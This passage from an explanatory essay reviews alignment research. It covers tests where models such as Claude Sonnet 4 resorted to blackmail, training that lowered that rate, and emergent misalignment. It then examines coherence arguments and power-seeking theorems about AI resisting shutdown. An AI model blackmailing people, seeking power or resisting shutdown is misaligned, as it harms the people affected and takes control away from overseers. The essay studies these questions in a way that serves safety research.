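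Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. The persona model would predict this, because a good explanation is stronger evidence of good values than resisting a temptation once, which many kinds of character might do.

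In the most efficient training data, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This data worked as well on the test as a set 28 times as large in which the AI faced the dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a separate audit of its behaviour. Another experiment cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about well-behaved AIs.

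Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The latter documents did make the model less aligned in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. OpenAI calls these early negative results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method.

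These findings don't necessarily conflict. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without improving other audits, so the effect of training may depend heavily on the examples. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that the examples also matter for bad character. They traced the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment to web texts about villains and domination. Training on those texts did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers derived from them did. Perhaps an answer in the Assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. That would not explain why Anthropic's stories worked, unless the model treated them as stories about AIs like itself.

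### Where human psychology misleads

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their model explains. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it has no aims and works like a simulation engine, so all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. They describe an experiment that doesn't fit either extreme well. A user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task it liked and one it disliked, and said that a coin toss would decide between them. The researchers stopped the text just before the result and had Claude continue the user's message. In one example, Claude gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The version from before assistant training usually gave the two results about equally often, so the Assistant's preferences had affected what Claude wrote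 as the user.

They also expect that much more training by trial and error could weaken the persona model, because it can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples to copy, as it has in chess programs. They had not noticed this during 2025.

Some language-model behaviour already looks unlike that of any human character. Marks and colleagues attribute mistakes such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 to a network that simulates the Assistant imperfectly, much as a novelist who knows no chemistry will write an unconvincing chemist. This may be right, but it makes the persona model harder to refute, because human-like behaviour is taken as support for it while strange behaviour is blamed only on the network's abilities. Li and colleagues found a more worrying case, which no theory of personality would predict. When they added a few random characters or words to the end of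 a question, the average harmfulness of answers from models with emergent misalignment varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model.

Human examples are also scarce for some of the situations that matter most for safety. People don't work alongside thousands of copies of themselves, and they aren't switched off and on again. Fiction covers some of these situations, but often with an AI that turns on its makers. Developers who want to know how an agent will respond to being copied or shut down should therefore test it in those situations, with several wordings, rather than assume it will act as a conscientious employee would.

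## Whether a highly capable AI must maximise a utility function

Developers can't test how an AI responds to shutdown until they have built it. Some AI safety researchers have therefore tried to work out how much more capable systems would behave from premises that should apply to any competent agent, whatever its training or persona. Their best-known attempt is the coherence argument, which is also the main reason given for modelling future AI without reference to human psychology. It has three steps:

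1. A highly capable AI won't let anyone exploit it, or knowingly give up something it values for nothing.
2. An agent that nobody can exploit in this way chooses as if it maximised expected utility.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility will tend to gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) traces the second step to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) defends the same step at length. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives a version in which an agent whose choices don't fit any consistent ranking must be following a "dominated" strategy, meaning that another strategy would do better in some way the agent cares about and no worse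 in any other.

### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this person has a slice of mushroom pizza and will pay one cent for any swap to a topping they prefer.

| Swap | Slice afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | 0 cents |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 1 cent |
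| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 2 cents |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 3 cents |

They now have the slice they started with and three cents less, and the seller can begin again. No utility function over toppings could produce these choices. If a cent has a utility of c, accepting all three swaps requires:

u(pineapple) − u(mushroom) > c

u(onion) − u(pineapple) > c

u(mushroom) − u(onion) > c

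The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3c, so the three conditions can't all be true.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to trade-offs with the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, the same money could have saved more lives. To avoid this, the administrator must act as if saving a life had one consistent price, setting aside complications with very large purchases. Yudkowsky adds that the administrator may never think of a price, so this is an as-if model.

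It is reasonable to expect a highly capable AI to avoid circular preferences, which could lead it to pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the same slice of pizza it started with. But avoiding circular preferences is not enough to give an agent a utility function, because its preferences must also be complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

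### Options an agent can't rank

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. Completeness rules it out, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the agent would prefer the egg with the extra dollar to the album.

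Gaps seem to make an agent vulnerable too. Call the egg with a dollar A+, the egg alone A, and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It might therefore swap A+ for B, then B for A, and end up a dollar poorer.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make either swap. Thornley proposes that it never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ to get B, so it refuses A and keeps the album.

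This rule blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences. It also never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A+ and must now choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X if X is worse than A+. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then both would be worse than A+, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up A+ to face that choice. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming can still lose, but Thornley attributes this to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

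The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume the fourth axiom, completeness. Thornley also checked the theorems that AI safety researchers usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own theorem includes no claim about exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments show that a person with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

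Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's idea into a formal rule for choosing between whole plans. He proved that an agent following it avoids foreseeable losses, even when it is unsure what will happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that even a perfectly rational agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility.

The debate matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build an AI that accepts being shut down. An AI with such a gap between staying on and being shut down would not prefer either, even if one came with a small added reward, so it would have no reason to use resources to prevent shutdown.

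### Whether the gaps would last

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reply that an agent with gaps has a reason to close them. They imagine themselves, John and David, sharing a pizza and changing its topping only when both agree. Their utilities are:

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

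If we treat the pair as one agent, it prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them, as with the egg and the album. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can therefore stay stuck with mushroom even though both would rather have pepperoni.

A contract can help them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 100 evenings they would have 20 chances to switch from mushroom to anchovy and 40 to switch from anchovy to pepperoni. John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, 20 evenings move from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair eat anchovy as often as before but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 20 evenings. Whichever way the coin falls, a single utility function can now describe the pair's choices.

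Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, though they don't present the argument as fully rigorous. For the argument to work, John and David must agree on how often each offer will come up, and they must be far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade. That combination is less odd for an AI, because a designer or training process could fix its preferences in advance.

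Petersen denies that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. An agent using his rule compares whole plans, so if it knew the odds, it would reject a plan that left it with mushroom more often than necessary. But the rule may in effect complete the agent's preferences. For example, after giving up A+ for B, Thornley's agent refuses to swap B for A, just as it would if it preferred B.

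Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He also proved that if an agent's options never change, its preferences don't become more complete. If unforeseen options keep appearing, its preferences become more complete, but only up to a limit. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this just moves all the completion to the first step.

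The objection is correct that someone who began watching after the mule's first step could describe it as a hay maximiser. But nobody could have worked out that utility function beforehand, and a second mule with the same preferences might walk the other way. For an AI with an off switch, the important question is whether it would give something up to improve its chances of staying on, and sticking to a path it has already chosen gives it no reason to do so.

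### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if capable agents do end up with complete preferences, the second step may tell us nothing about what they will do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function if the outcomes are whole histories of the world. Consider a robot that does nothing but twitch. It is a perfect maximiser of this function:

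u(h) = 1 if h is the history in which it twitches exactly as it does

u(h) = 0 for every other history

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that any record of behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. This includes a person who pays three cents to end up with the slice of pizza they started with, since they might enjoy swapping. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares this with a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home. The traveller has less money but wanted the trip.

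The argument's second and third steps therefore work best with different kinds of utility function. If utility depends only on the world's final state, a maximiser may well want resources, but the second step needs an argument that the agent's preferences are complete. If utility can depend on the whole history, the second step is true of every agent, including the twitching robot, and the third step doesn't follow.

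*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training may supply such a connection. Developers grade AI systems largely by results, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system that went in circles would get low grades, so training would tend to remove any preference for doing so. Competition would have a similar effect, because customers pay for systems that get things done.

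This makes it likely that capable AI systems will choose actions partly for their results, and Shah himself expects people to build goal-directed AI. But the prediction is based on facts about training and markets, and the theorem adds little support.

### Maximisers with limits

An AI that is very good at getting results may still not aim to control the world. The third step of the argument assumes a utility function that depends only on the state of the world and covers as much of the world as the AI can affect. A developer could instead aim to give the AI a utility function that depends on its own actions.

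Suppose a reference program always finds the most profitable trade on a stock market. A developer could build a second program with this utility function:

- 1 if the reference program's trade is legal and the second program makes the same trade
- 1 if the reference program's trade is illegal and the second program makes no trade
- 0 in every other case

The second program maximises expected utility, and it trades as profitably as the reference program whenever the best trade is legal. It would not make an illegal trade, however profitable, because its utility function doesn't include profit.

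A developer can also limit the actions that a system considers. A chess program searches only through legal moves, and it plays chess far better than any person. It could search further if it took over other computers, but that isn't one of the moves it compares. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend tools that are "locally coherent" in a similar sense, with consistent preferences within one task but none about the rest of the world.

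These limits have drawbacks. The developer of the trading program might have to train two systems instead of one, and the reference program could itself be dangerous. Actions are also harder to grade than results, because profits come in every day but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. If the graders miss some violations, the program may learn to hide them.

Developers still have commercial reasons to accept such drawbacks. A company that lets an AI manage its accounts doesn't want the AI to empty them to pursue some larger goal. These reasons weaken if developers are racing each other, or if people want AI systems to have very broad authority. Limits learned in training also may not survive when an AI becomes much more capable or helps to design its successor.

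### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) expressed the third step mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, each of which has a reward. The next state depends on the agent's action and possibly on chance. The agent follows an optimal policy, the plan that collects the most reward.

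Their theorem compares two actions, where the choices open to the agent after the first include a copy of all those open after the second. For any reward function, across all possible ways of shuffling its rewards among the states, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second.

Suppose an agent can shut itself down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and then settle in one of three others. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and only the final state's reward counts. Of the 24 possible orders, six give the highest reward to the off state. An optimal agent therefore stays on in the other 18, or 75% of cases. If staying on gave it a choice of 99 states, the figure would be 99%.

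Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. In the example, the off state has a power of 2.5, the average of the four rewards. Staying on has a power of 3.75, because the agent can pick the best of three.

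They also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem does not come close to showing that AI will disempower humanity. Power in this sense is the ability to get whatever one values, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Thorstad also points out that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

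Another of Thorstad's objections concerns how the modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states where the agent does something like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and staying on still leads to three, the best state is in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 cases. By the same reasoning as before, about 77% of agents would choose to go there. Hardly anyone would rely on this as a safety measure, because a sophisticated AI would presumably regard ten ways of counting sheep as much the same. If so, the number of states on each side is not a good guide to whether an AI would resist shutdown.

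Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Getting a probability from the theorem requires assuming that training is about equally likely to produce each shuffle, which developers try hard to prevent. The theorem does support a more modest conclusion, that an AI with arbitrary goals is unlikely to accept being switched off, so developers have to aim for that acceptance.

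Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to agents that are far from optimal. Their version depends on whether changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. In the example with four states, a satisficer that picks at random between the two best states also stays on in 75% of cases, as does a Boltzmann-rational agent on average. If the theorems do point to a danger, showing that an AI doesn't maximise utility doesn't prove that it is safe.

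Turner later came to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI alignment. He thinks the 2021 paper strongly encouraged readers to mistake reward for a trained agent's goal. Reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and the resulting network may have a different goal. He still likes the mathematics but considers the 2022 paper more relevant to real systems.

### Ideal agents and trained ones

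Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He defends the idealised model anyway, because a powerful AI's mistakes may be too subtle for people to notice. It would then look coherent to us, much as a strong chess program seems flawless to an amateur opponent.

Idealisation can also be useful in designing safeguards. A developer who wants a safeguard to work against the most capable opponent imaginable shouldn't count on the opponent getting tired, copying its colleagues or fearing losses more than it values gains. People have these weaknesses, but a stronger system might have none of them. The developer can instead ask what an agent would do if it always found the best way to reach a harmful goal, which requires no psychology.

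However, some limits apply to any computer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can choose in a reasonable amount of time and still satisfy the axioms. Suppose an AI has to make 30 yes-or-no decisions that all affect one another. There are about a billion combinations to compare, and with 100 decisions there are about 10³⁰. Each further decision doubles the work, so even an enormous increase in computing power would let the AI handle only a few more. A very capable AI would use shortcuts, though they might not be the ones people use.

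The worst case also requires a harmful goal, and the coherence argument doesn't explain where that goal would come from. Studies of trained systems provide some evidence. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A researcher could write down a utility function for this agent afterwards, but would have needed to know about its training to predict the mistake.

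Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as AI systems train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's behaviour doesn't always match the preferences it states. The same model began to praise Nazis after Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code.

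Some alternatives to the ideal-agent model do not rely on human psychology. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest reasoning from how a system's training works, or from which kinds of AI would be economically competitive or would survive and spread. Reasoning from training gives the most specific predictions, but they may fail when developers switch to a new design. The idealised model would still apply because it assumes so little about how the system is built, but for the same reason it predicts very little until someone specifies a goal.

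Researchers could check whether AI systems are becoming more like the ideal. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models chose more decisively, but decisiveness doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. To distinguish them, researchers could use Thornley's test with the extra dollar. They would find pairs of outcomes between which a model has no clear preference, improve one slightly, and see whether the model now chooses it reliably. They could then offer the model a series of trades that would leave it worse off. If newer models keep their gaps but refuse the losing trades, Thornley's rule describes them better than a utility function. If the gaps disappear as models improve, that would be evidence for the second step of the coherence argument.
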